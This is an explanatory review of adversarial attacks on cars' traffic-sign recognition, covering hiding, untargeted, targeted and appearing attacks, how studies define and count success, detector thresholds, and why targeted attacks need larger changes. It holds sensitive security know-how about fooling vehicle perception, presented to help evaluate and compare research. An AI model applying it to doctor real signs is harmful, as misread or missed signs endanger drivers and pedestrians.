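# Targeted, untargeted and hiding attacks on the vision systems of cars

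## How does a car's camera system read a road sign, and how can it be fooled?

In a car with traffic sign recognition, a camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, and software finds the signs and works out what each one means. Depending on the car, the result appears as a symbol on the dashboard, triggers a warning when the driver goes too fast, or helps control the car's speed. An adversarial attack on this system deliberately changes what the camera sees, for example by altering a sign, so that the software misreads or misses a sign that a person would still read correctly. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, mostly against models in the laboratory and more recently against cars on sale to the public.

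Cameras that read road signs are now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras at thirteen. In the European Union, all new cars sold from July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, carmakers may choose a sound, a vibration, a push back through the accelerator pedal or gentle automatic slowing, and the driver can override any of them.

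Such a system may use maps as well as the camera. But the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) gives a real sign with a number on it precedence over any other information in the car. Under that principle, a map would not override a doctored speed-limit sign that the camera misreads. The Commission cited vandalised and manipulated signs as one reason why the driver stays responsible for obeying the limit.

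### From the camera image to the brakes

A car's camera delivers a stream of still images, called frames, in which a stop sign starts as a handful of pixels and grows as the car approaches. In each frame, the software has to find the sign and then decide which sign it is. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), describes these as separate tasks, detection and classification. It also points out that signs are unusually exposed to attack because no other sensor can correct the camera's mistake. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, helps a car notice a pedestrian that the camera missed, but it does not back up the camera's reading of a sign.

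After reading a sign, some cars only show the driver a symbol, while others act on the sign. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, describes a car that stops for stop signs by itself if the driver has switched on cruise control or automatic steering. Once the cameras detect a stop sign, the display shows a notice and a red line where the car will stop. The car stops at the line and moves on when the driver presses the accelerator. GPS and map data help, but Tesla cautions that even the newest map lacks some stop signs, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras. If no red line appears, the car does not slow down. In a car that only shows a symbol, missing the same sign means that the driver gets no reminder.

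Manufacturers do not publish the models inside their cars, so most research uses openly available ones, and these come in three designs.

An **image classifier** assigns one label to an image, usually a crop that shows a single sign. It computes a score for each possible class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores add up to 1, so people commonly read them as probabilities. A crop with 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.04 spread over everything else is labeled "stop". A crop with 0.35 for "stop" and 0.34 for "yield" is also labeled "stop", but a tiny change in the image is enough to flip the label. Unless its designers add a class for "nothing here", the classifier labels every image as some sign, even if the image contains none.

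An **object detector** finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a widely used detector at the time, does this. The model divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it outputs a position and size, a box confidence (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 object classes. The software then multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product is below a cut-off, called the detection threshold. Finally, it removes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one.

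Suppose a detector gives a box a confidence of 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9. The product is 0.72, and the detector reports the sign. If something in the scene lowers the box confidence to 0.2, the product falls to 0.18. The detector then drops the sign at a threshold of 0.25, the default for YOLO v2, even though "stop sign" is still by far the most likely class for that box. It would keep the sign at a threshold of 0.1, which Eykholt and colleagues used in their experiments. Whether a detector misses a sign therefore depends partly on the threshold an engineer chose, and a lower threshold also produces more false detections.

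In a **detect-then-classify pipeline**, a detector with a single class, "sign", finds the signs, the software cuts each one out of the image, and a separate classifier names it. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), the steps are separate because detectors that locate and name objects in one step get worse as the number of classes rises. Road signs have many classes, with 313 in one worldwide dataset in the 2023 survey.

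Much of the research tests attacks on the classifier alone, using neatly cropped pictures. Those experiments assume that a detector has already found the altered sign and framed it well. On a road, the detector has to do this before the alteration can confuse the classifier.

Papers also use "two-stage" in different ways. Eykholt and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use it for detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions of the image and then label each one. Zimmer and colleagues use it for the pipeline with a separate classifier, and they list Faster R-CNN among the single-stage models. It is safer to call both Faster R-CNN and YOLO object detectors, and to keep "detect-then-classify pipeline" for systems with a separate classifier.

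### Altered images and altered signs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes attacks with such inputs as evasion attacks: the attacker leaves the finished model as it is and changes only what goes into it. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the idea into symbols. Let *f* be the model, *x* the original image and *g*(*x*) the altered one. The alteration is adversarial if

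*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*), while *D*(*g*(*x*), *x*) < *ε*.

Here *D* measures how much the altered image differs from the original, and *ε* is the maximum difference allowed. Without that limit, painting the whole sign black would meet the definition. Work on road signs often applies the limit loosely. Eykholt and colleagues accepted changes that anyone could see, as long as they looked like graffiti or an odd effect of the light and a person could still tell what the sign was.

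A hiding attack makes the detector miss the sign, an untargeted attack causes any wrong label, and a targeted attack causes the particular wrong label the attacker wanted.

Where the attacker intervenes makes a large difference. A digital attack changes the pixels of an image directly, each by any amount the attacker chooses. Eykholt and colleagues note that this implicitly assumes the attacker controls the car's camera or the data coming from it. Modas and colleagues leave such attacks out of their review because they consider an intruder with that much access a problem for ordinary cybersecurity. A physical attack changes the scene that the camera photographs. The attacker can't control the distance, angle, light or blur in any given frame, so the alteration has to work as these vary.

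Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. A classifier receives an image in which the sign is centred and fills most of the frame. In a detector's image, the sign shifts position and grows as the car moves. It passes from one grid cell to the next, so an alteration that works in one cell must also work in neighbouring cells. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings to help recognise it. NIST also rates object detectors as more challenging to attack than classifiers.

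Because road tests are slow, many papers simulate the physical change on stored photographs and report digital results. These simulations can underestimate how well an attack works. Zimmer and colleagues used infrared light to alter the appearance of signs, and their success rates were 88 to 94 percent on simulated images and 100 percent on photographs taken under real infrared light.

### What the attacker knows

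In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's design, parameters and training data. Hardly anyone outside the manufacturer has that access for a production car, but NIST defends the assumption as a way of testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see the model's outputs or nothing at all. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge of the model gray-box.

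Black-box attackers who can see a model's outputs work by submitting inputs, called queries, and observing the results. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can tell after every query whether a change helped, even slightly. With only the label, the attacker learns from most queries just that the label has not changed yet. According to NIST, recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier.

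Zimmer and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scores, for example through a debug interface in the car, and add that a user could also watch the dashboard. The dashboard is a weak substitute because it shows only whether a sign was detected, without scores. Wang and colleagues also found that the cars they tested do not generally display detections as they happen. All three car models that could read speed limits showed the new limit only when the car was passing the sign.

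An attacker with no access to the target model can still build an attack on a model they do have and transfer it to the target. Wang and colleagues used this approach to test production cars because the cars' software is closed and there is no generally effective way to reconstruct it. It is hard to predict how much less effective an attack will be after transfer. Eykholt and colleagues made an altered stop-sign poster using YOLO v2 and then showed it to Faster R-CNN. Indoors, the poster defeated YOLO v2 in 85.6 percent of video frames and Faster R-CNN in 85.9 percent. Outdoors, the figures were 72.5 and 40.2 percent.

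### The signs that researchers use

Two collections of sign photographs dominate research on sign classifiers. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds 51,839 images in 43 classes. LISA is a smaller American set with 47 types of sign, which researchers often trim. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, used a version of LISA with the 16 most common classes and 6,834 images. They followed the usual practice of shrinking every picture in both sets to 32 by 32 pixels, and the pictures show very little besides the sign.

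Work on detectors often relies instead on COCO, a general collection of photographs of everyday objects. The stop sign is the only road sign among its classes. This partly explains why so many papers test attacks on stop signs. It also limits what those papers can show, because a detector trained on COCO has no class for speed-limit signs and so cannot mistake a stop sign for one. Wang and colleagues needed a detector for American speed-limit signs, so they had to train one on another dataset.

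The better reason to test stop and speed-limit signs is that missing them is dangerous. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and 25 mph signs, which Wang and colleagues also tested, are usually on residential streets and near schools. These signs were also the most common targets in earlier work, so new attacks on them are easy to compare with old ones. As a result, there is much less evidence on yield or no-entry signs.

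### How studies count success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack meets its own criterion. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt, so their percentages can be compared only after checking that their definitions match.

In their tests on datasets, Zimmer and colleagues count each photograph as one attempt. Eykholt and colleagues count video frames, so their 72.5 percent success rate outdoors means that YOLO v2 still found the stop sign in more than a quarter of the frames. Wang and colleagues count drives past the sign, and they called an attack a success only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and as it passes a speed-limit sign. These measures can give very different results. Some cars remember a detected sign until they have driven past it, so detecting it in a few frames may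 be enough to defeat an attack that succeeded in all the others.

Readers also need to check what counts as a successful attack. For a targeted attack, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) count only the cases in which the model outputs the label the attacker chose. They note that a success rate of zero therefore does not prove that the model read the sign correctly, because it may have given another wrong label every time.

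Their results also show how much an attack's success depends on the model. They printed altered stop signs, fixed them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Against classifiers trained on LISA, an attack using an unobtrusive alteration succeeded in 100 percent of cases with one model, 52 percent with another and never with a third. The first was LISA-CNN, a small network that researchers have used as a standard test for new attacks since 2017. In digital tests, general-purpose image classifiers of similar or smaller size were mostly much harder to attack than LISA-CNN and its German counterpart, GTSRB-CNN. Many of the high success rates in this literature therefore come from unusually easy targets.

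## What separates hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks?

Hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks differ in which wrong outputs count as a success. Zimmer and colleagues wrote the three aims as formulas that researchers can use to work out whether an attack succeeded and how close a failed one came.

### Criteria and margins

Let *C*(*x*) be the label that a classifier gives an image *x*, *s* the source class (the true label), *t* the target class and *x′* the altered image. Let *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ be the scores of *s* and *t* on *x′*, and *τ* the detection threshold.

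| Attack | Succeeds when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | *C*(*x′*) ≠ *s* | *p*ₛ minus the highest score of any other class |
| Targeted | *C*(*x′*) = *t* | highest score of any class other than *t*, minus *p*ₜ |
| Hiding | no box for the object passes *τ* | highest class score minus *τ* |

The margin measures how far the attack is from success. It is positive while the attack fails and negative when it succeeds. The untargeted and targeted criteria apply to a classifier, but the hiding criterion needs a detector because a plain classifier always outputs a class.

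Suppose a model recognizes four types of sign. The top row below shows its scores for a clean photograph of a stop sign, and the bottom row shows its scores after an attacker alters the sign. The attacker's target class is the 80 speed limit, and the detection threshold is 0.25.

| | Stop | Yield | Limit 30 | Limit 80 | Untargeted margin | Targeted margin | Hiding margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
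| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Altered | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

After the alteration, "yield" scores 0.10 higher than "stop", so the untargeted attack succeeds. The targeted attack fails because the score for the 80 limit, though doubled, is still 0.30 below that of "yield". The hiding attack also fails because the top score of 0.40 is above the threshold, so the detector would still report a sign, though the wrong one.

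If the attacker had named "yield" as the target, the same altered sign would have been a targeted success, with a margin of −0.10. With the 30 limit as the target, the attack would have failed by 0.20. A targeted success rate therefore depends on both the alteration and the target.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, since the target class is by definition a wrong label, but an untargeted success may produce a wrong label other than the target. For any one altered image, the targeted margin is at least as large as the untargeted margin, because the best score among classes other than *t* is at least *p*ₛ, and *p*ₜ is at most the best score among classes other than *s*.

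Hiding does not fit into this nesting. A detector reports a label only if its score passes the threshold, so an alteration that pushes every score below the threshold hides the sign and therefore fails as a targeted attack.

In this example, no alteration could hide the sign, because four scores that add up to 1 cannot all be below the threshold of 0.25. This limit comes from a simplification in the formulas of Zimmer and colleagues, which give each box only class scores that add up to 1. Detectors such as YOLO v2 also multiply each class score by the box confidence. If the alteration also cuts the box confidence to 0.5, the four products are 0.15, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The hiding margin becomes −0.05, and the detector drops the sign.

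In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022), an attack counts as hiding a sign if the highest value of this product is above 0.25 for the clean sign and below 0.25 for the altered one.

### Missed signs and relabelled signs

In the worked example, the detector reports a yield sign where a stop sign stands. Whether the stop sign counts as hidden depends on whose definition one uses, and the formulas of Zimmer and colleagues support both answers. Their written criterion for hiding is that the detector's output no longer contains a box with the source class, and the relabelled sign meets it. But their margin is below zero only if every class score is under the threshold. Here the margin is 0.15, so by that measure the sign is not hidden.

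They search for alterations using the margin and state that a hiding attack requires a negative margin, so most of the successes they count are probably signs that the detector missed. But they calculate the success rate from the written criterion, which would also count a sign that the detector found and misread.

Eykholt and colleagues used a looser definition. They counted every video frame in which YOLO v2 did not report a stop sign, even if it reported something else in the same place. They called this a "Disappearance Attack" and described it as untargeted. The name makes sense because the attacker wants the label "stop sign" gone and does not care what, if anything, replaces it.

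*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same criterion, though its aim was to make the detector Faster R-CNN mistake stop signs for other objects. Its untargeted success rate includes the cases in which the detector detected nothing. Unlike a classifier, a detector can report both a stop sign and the target class in the same place, so the paper counts a targeted attack as successful only if the target class had the highest confidence of all the classes detected.

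An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the criterion. In *ShapeShifter*, one altered sign meant to pass for a sports ball scored 40 percent on the targeted criterion and 93 percent on the untargeted one, from the same photographs. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) listed ShapeShifter among hiding attacks when they compared it with their own, although ShapeShifter's main aim was to produce a chosen wrong label.

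Other researchers distinguish hiding a sign from making the detector misread it. Jia and colleagues use the highest product over all classes, so they don't count a sign as hidden if the detector confidently misreads it. Chow, Liu and colleagues are stricter about location in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), where they count an object as vanished only if no box of any class covers the place where the detector found it before.

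Chow and colleagues also use "targeted" differently from most work on road signs. They call an attack targeted if the attacker has decided in advance what kind of error to cause, whether that is making objects vanish, inventing objects or forcing a chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any incorrect result, including missing, invented and mislabelled objects. In one of their examples, an untargeted method made a detector report false objects in three of four pictures and miss both cats in the fourth.

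The 2024 paper *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, which builds on an attack algorithm from Chow's group, follows this usage. It classes mislabelling and vanishing as targeted attacks because both give the attacker precise control over the result. The disappearance attack that Eykholt describes as untargeted would be targeted under this definition.

In *DETOUR* (2026), "targeted" refers to the victim, not to the label the detector outputs. The paper covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a trigger later causes the error. In "targeted disappearance", the detector misses every object of one chosen class in an image, and in "global disappearance", it misses every object of any class. Outside driving, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses "altering attack" for what road-sign papers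 call a targeted attack, and it requires that the original object disappear and that the target class appear.

The safest way to tell these attacks apart is to ignore their names and check which outputs count as a success. The comparison below covers five of the studies and the two outcomes that cause most of the confusion.

| Study | Detector reports nothing | Detector reports a different sign or object |
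|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Success, called untargeted | Also a success |
| Chen and colleagues | Untargeted success | Untargeted success, and targeted if it is the chosen class |
| Chow and colleagues | Vanishing, which they class as targeted | Not vanishing; mislabelling if it is the chosen class |
| Jia and colleagues | Hiding | Not hiding; untargeted, and targeted if it is the chosen class |
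| Zimmer and colleagues | Hiding | Hiding by the written criterion, not by the margin |

The terms hiding, untargeted and targeted describe only what the attacker intended. The attack can cause a different kind of error, especially on a model it wasn't designed for. Chow and colleagues made alterations using one detector and tested them on three others. One alteration, designed to make objects vanish, also fooled another detector but had a different effect. For someone assessing a car, a count of what the system actually reported matters more than the attacker's aim.

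### Signs that are not there

Hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks all start from a real sign, whereas an appearing attack makes the detector report an object where there is none. Eykholt et al. called this a "Creation Attack" and gave preliminary results in which YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. Zhao et al. and Jia et al. define it as making the detector take a planted object for the class the attacker wants, such as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit.

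An appearing attack and a targeted attack both aim for a high score for a chosen class *t*, but they start from different points. In a targeted attack, the true label begins with a high score, and the target class has to overtake it. In the worked example, "stop" began 0.55 ahead of the 80 limit. An appearing attack has no true label to overcome, but it has to make the detector confident that an object is present, which is already the case in a targeted attack. With the threshold of 0.1 that Eykholt and colleagues used for YOLO v2, a box with a confidence of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 just reaches the cut-off.

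*Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) surveys targeted attacks that all relabel objects the detector has already found, so an attacker can't apply them directly to an image with no objects. Results for targeted attacks on real signs are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could make a detector see a sign that isn't there, and vice versa.

Some definitions leave out the chosen class. Chow and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector reports more objects after the attack than before, whatever the extra objects are. Because their formula compares only totals, an attack that made the detector miss one real sign and report one false sign would count as a failure, although the detector had made two mistakes.

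An appearing attack also requires that people not see the sign the detector reports. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests this explicitly, because an ordinary stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign without being an attack. In its user study, 21 percent of participants took the paper's own planted objects for a normal sign. The figure was 68 percent for a version of an earlier method that included the word "STOP", and the paper concludes that this version generally does not qualify as an appearing attack. A success rate against a detector doesn't measure what people see, so it can overstate the result if most people would also see a stop sign.

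In road-sign tests by Zhao and colleagues, hiding attacks worked better from far away and appearing attacks worked better close up. Hiding attacks had an average success rate of 89 percent at 20 to 25 metres, against 70 percent at 10 to 15 metres. The researchers attribute this to the detector recognising the sign better as the camera approaches. On a cloudy day, appearing attacks succeeded in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres from every angle tested, then weakened with distance. An average over a whole approach therefore depends on the share of frames taken from far away. A larger share would raise the success rate for hiding attacks and lower it for appearing attacks.

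### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Hiding may be easier than a targeted attack, but a 70 percent success rate for hiding in one paper and a 50 percent rate for a targeted attack in another would not be enough to show it, even if both teams used the same sign and detector.

One difference is how the detector's score threshold affects each attack. Raising the threshold makes hiding easier, because a smaller drop in the score is enough. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) shows an altered image in which a detector found nothing at a threshold of 0.50 but still found objects, if inaccurately, at 0.25. Raising the threshold makes a targeted attack on a detector harder, because the false label's score has to pass it too.

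Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold of Faster R-CNN from its default of 0.50 to 0.30 to make their test stricter. The lower threshold is stricter for the part of their untargeted rate that comes from missed signs, but more lenient for the targeted attack. The detector took a sign for a person in 13 photographs, and by the confidence scores they list, it would have detected nothing in 4 of these at the default threshold. The targeted rate would then fall from 87 to 60 percent, while the untargeted rate would stay at 93 percent.

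Thresholds also complicate comparisons between detectors within one paper. Eykholt and colleagues tested YOLO v2 at a threshold of 0.1 and used a version of Faster R-CNN with a default of 0.8. A stop sign that scored 0.7 would count as a failed attack on YOLO v2 and a successful one on Faster R-CNN. Their indoor success rates of 85.6 and 85.9 percent therefore don't prove that the attack transferred without loss, because the test on Faster R-CNN was much easier to pass. Readers can't correct for this because the two models' scores are not on a common scale.

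Whether an object counts as hidden also depends on the rule for matching boxes. Researchers usually measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by half their width, they share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000, a ratio of one third. With a cut-off of 0.5, the formula of Chow and colleagues counts the object as vanished, although the detector has drawn a box over half of it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which deals with pedestrians, rejects this rule for driving. It counts an attack as failed if any predicted box overlaps the person, on the grounds that a car that perceives part of a pedestrian can still react.

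Detectors also miss clean signs, particularly distant ones, and a study that counts those misses as successes overstates the attack's effect. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which tests attacks in reconstructions of real scenes, therefore reports an "attack gain" for untargeted and hiding attacks, which is the success rate with the alteration minus the failure rate without it. For targeted attacks it reports the plain success rate. That seems reasonable, because a model that misreads a clean sign will seldom happen to choose the label the attacker wanted, but it means that the two sets of figures measure different things.

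The same attack can have different success rates under these conventions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector misses a clean sign in 20 of 100 frames and the altered sign in 70, including the same 20. Eykholt and colleagues would count all 70 misses, for a success rate of 70 percent. The attack gain is 50 percentage points. Chow and colleagues would consider only the 80 frames in which the detector found the clean sign, and 50 of 80 is 62.5 percent. Jia and colleagues would count the same 50 successes but divide by all 100 frames, which gives 50 percent.

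Jia's team also uses different denominators for different attacks. For hiding and appearing attacks it counts every frame, but for untargeted and targeted attacks it counts only the frames in which the detector reads the clean sign correctly. With the numbers above, success in the same 50 frames would score 62.5 percent for an untargeted attack and 50 percent for a hiding attack.

In their own test from a moving car, Jia and colleagues recorded success rates of 92.87 percent for the targeted attack and 90.48 percent for the untargeted one. The two attacks used different signs and separate footage, so the 2.4-point gap doesn't show which aim is easier. It also doesn't contradict the rule that every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because that rule applies to one altered sign in one set of frames.

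Some tests cannot distinguish hiding attacks from untargeted ones. When the same team drove a production car past the 40 km/h signs it had altered, it judged both kinds of attack by whether the car failed to display the correct limit afterwards. This could not show whether the system had missed the sign or misread it.

The criteria for hiding and appearing attacks differ even more in cars with spatial memorization, which keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Wang and colleagues note that a hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, a hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each moment succeeds at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent. An appearing attack that works only 10 percent of the time succeeds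 at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 percent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the moments are not independent and the true gap would be narrower. Even so, a hiding attack that looks nine times as effective frame by frame may be the weaker of the two in the car.

Studies could avoid much of this by publishing the model's output for each test instead of a single percentage. Chen and colleagues did so for their indoor tests, listing the detected class and confidence at each of 15 camera positions. Anyone can recount those results with a different threshold or definition of success, as with the person sign above.

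## Why is a chosen wrong answer harder to force than any wrong answer?

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but the reverse is not always true. For the same images, model and perturbation space (the set of all changes the attacker can make), the best possible untargeted attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack on any single target class. This argument does not depend on any facts about neural networks.

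An untargeted attack can succeed on an image exactly when the attacker can force at least one wrong label, and this limits the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates. Suppose a model has only three wrong labels for a stop sign, and that out of 100 photographs an attacker can force "yield" on 30, "30 limit" on 25 and "80 limit" on 10. The best possible untargeted success rate is 30 percent, the same as for "yield" alone, if these sets of photographs overlap as much as possible, and 65 percent if they don't overlap at all.

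If a model has only two classes, there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. With many classes, a targeted attack can be much harder. The German sign benchmark GTSRB has 42 wrong labels for each sign, so an untargeted success rate of 84 percent would guarantee only that at least one wrong label can be forced in at least 2 percent of the images.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of attacking every class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image. A chosen class is usually farther away than the nearest wrong one, so forcing it usually takes a much larger change to the image.

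### How far away each label is

An image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A small change to the image moves the point a short distance. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and an attack has to move the point out of its starting region.

The distances are easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which gives each class *j* a raw score

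*z*ⱼ(*x*) = *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ

and picks the class with the highest one. Here *w*ⱼ is a list of weights, one for each number in the image, and *b*ⱼ is a constant. (A neural network also computes raw scores and then converts them into the scores that add up to 1, without changing their order.) On the boundary between the source class *s* and another class *j*, the two raw scores are equal. The distance from the image to that boundary is

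*d*ⱼ = (*z*ₛ(*x*) − *z*ⱼ(*x*)) / ‖*w*ₛ − *w*ⱼ‖.

The top of the fraction is the score gap the attacker has to close. The bottom is the length of the difference between the two weight lists, which is how much the gap shrinks per unit of distance if the point moves straight toward the boundary.

Suppose that for a photograph of a stop sign, the score for "yield" is 2 below the score for "stop" and the score for the 80 limit is 6 below it. If the weight difference has length 4 in both cases, dividing each gap by 4 puts the boundary with "yield" 0.5 away and the boundary with the 80 limit 1.5 away. An attacker who can move the image by at most 1 can change the classifier's answer to "yield" but not to the 80 limit. An untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest boundary, so the distance it has to move the image is the smallest *d*ⱼ.

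A class with a lower score than the runner-up can be nearer. A runner-up that trails the top class by 2, with a weight difference of length 2, is 1.0 away, while a class that trails by 3, with a weight difference of length 6, is 0.5 away.

Crossing the boundary between the original class and the target class may not be enough for a targeted attack, because the target must also outscore every other class. In the same example, suppose the raw scores start at 6 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 0 for the 80 limit, and the attacker moves straight toward the boundary between "stop" and the 80 limit. Each unit of distance adds 4 to the score for the 80 limit, but it also adds 2.4 to the score for "yield", because the weights of those two classes point partly in the same direction.

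| Distance moved | Stop | Yield | Limit 80 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.2 | 2 | Stop |
| 1 | 6 | 6.4 | 4 | Yield |
| 1.5 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 | Yield |
| 2 | 6 | 8.8 | 8 | Yield |
| 3 | 6 | 11.2 | 12 | Limit 80 |

At a distance of 1.5, the 80 limit scores the same as "stop", as the formula predicts, but "yield" scores higher than both. Along this straight line, the 80 limit has the highest score only after 2.5. A path that bends away from "yield" gives the 80 limit the highest score after about 1.58, which is still more than 1.5. The distance *d*ₜ to the boundary with the target class *t* is therefore only a lower bound on the distance a targeted attack must cover.

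Adding classes to such a model never narrows the gap in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks, and it can widen it. If the existing scores stay the same, a new class can shrink the regions of the old classes but cannot enlarge them. A smaller region for the true label is easier to leave, and a smaller region for the target is harder to hit.

Neural networks are not linear, and the boundaries between their regions curve, but a linear approximation is still useful over short distances. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, relies on this approximation. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) explains that the algorithm treats the network as linear, finds the nearest boundary, moves the image there, and repeats these steps if the label has not changed.

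Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, recorded the labels that five classifiers gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The altered versions lay on a plane through the original photograph, with one axis along the direction to which one of the models was most sensitive and the other in a random direction. No model produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, and one produced only nine. An attacker confined to that plane could easily force a wrong label but could not force most of the labels.

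A single plane is a tiny part of a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, and other labels lay in directions outside it. When the team searched without limiting itself to a plane, it was able to force the chosen label on the attacked model for all 100 test images.

### What the extra distance costs

Carlini and Wagner measured these distances on real networks in 2016, with full access to the models and direct control of the pixels. They attacked each image towards different target classes and reported the distances for the easiest class, the average over randomly chosen classes, and the hardest class. The figures below come from their attack that minimises the straight-line distance between the original and altered image, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, each in ten classes.

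| Dataset | Easiest class | Average class | Hardest class | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The ratio is largest for ImageNet, which has by far the most classes. That fits the geometry, although the datasets also differ in image size and in the networks trained on them. The ImageNet figures for the hardest class probably understate the spread, because Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes instead of trying them all. The CIFAR-10 ratio is somewhat too high because the network misread about a fifth of the clean images, which then counted as untargeted successes without any change.

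Their attack reached the chosen label on every image, even for the hardest class. If an attacker can alter every pixel and has no limit on the total change, a targeted attack on an undefended classifier hardly ever has to fail, but it needs a larger change than an untargeted one. The same pattern appeared when they minimised the number of altered pixels instead. On ImageNet, they had to alter an average of 48 of an image's roughly 89,000 pixels when any wrong label would do, 410 for an average target and 5,200 for the hardest. When an experiment's rules or road conditions limit the size of the change, attacks that need larger changes succeed less often.

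A weak attack makes the gap between forcing any wrong answer and forcing a chosen one look wider than the distances alone would. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack that alters the whole image in one step, always found some wrong label on ImageNet, but it hit a randomly chosen target in only 2 percent of cases and the hardest target in none. A version that takes many small steps hit the hardest target in 98 percent of cases. When a paper reports a huge gap, part of it may come from a weak attack.

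An attacker who sees only the model's labels needs more queries to force a chosen wrong label than to force any wrong label. The first "yield" ends an untargeted attack, but an attacker who wants the 80 limit learns almost nothing from it about how close that label is. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* that targeted attacks of this kind usually need 5,000 to 50,000 queries. They cite a recent method that used 5,000 queries on ImageNet and succeeded in 36 to 48 percent of cases. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries comes from different experiments, so the ratio between the two figures does not measure how many more queries it takes to force a chosen label.

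### Does a chosen label carry over to another model?

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks was once widest in transfer attacks. Liu and colleagues took 100 images that all five of their ImageNet classifiers read correctly, altered them to fool one classifier at a time, and showed the results to the other four. The other models misread between 61 and 95 percent of the images with untargeted alterations, but gave the chosen label for 0 to 4 percent with targeted ones.

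They then built each alteration on four classifiers together and tested it on the fifth. The fifth gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 percent of the targeted images, depending on which classifier they had left out. It misread 94 to 100 percent of the untargeted images, although these had been changed much less, typically by about 17 brightness steps per pixel out of 255, compared with about 30 for the targeted images.

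The same team also uploaded targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. The researchers judged that 76 percent of the images built on four models received labels unrelated to their true content, and 18 percent received labels close to the target. Both figures come from the same set of images, so differences in images or effort cannot explain the gap.

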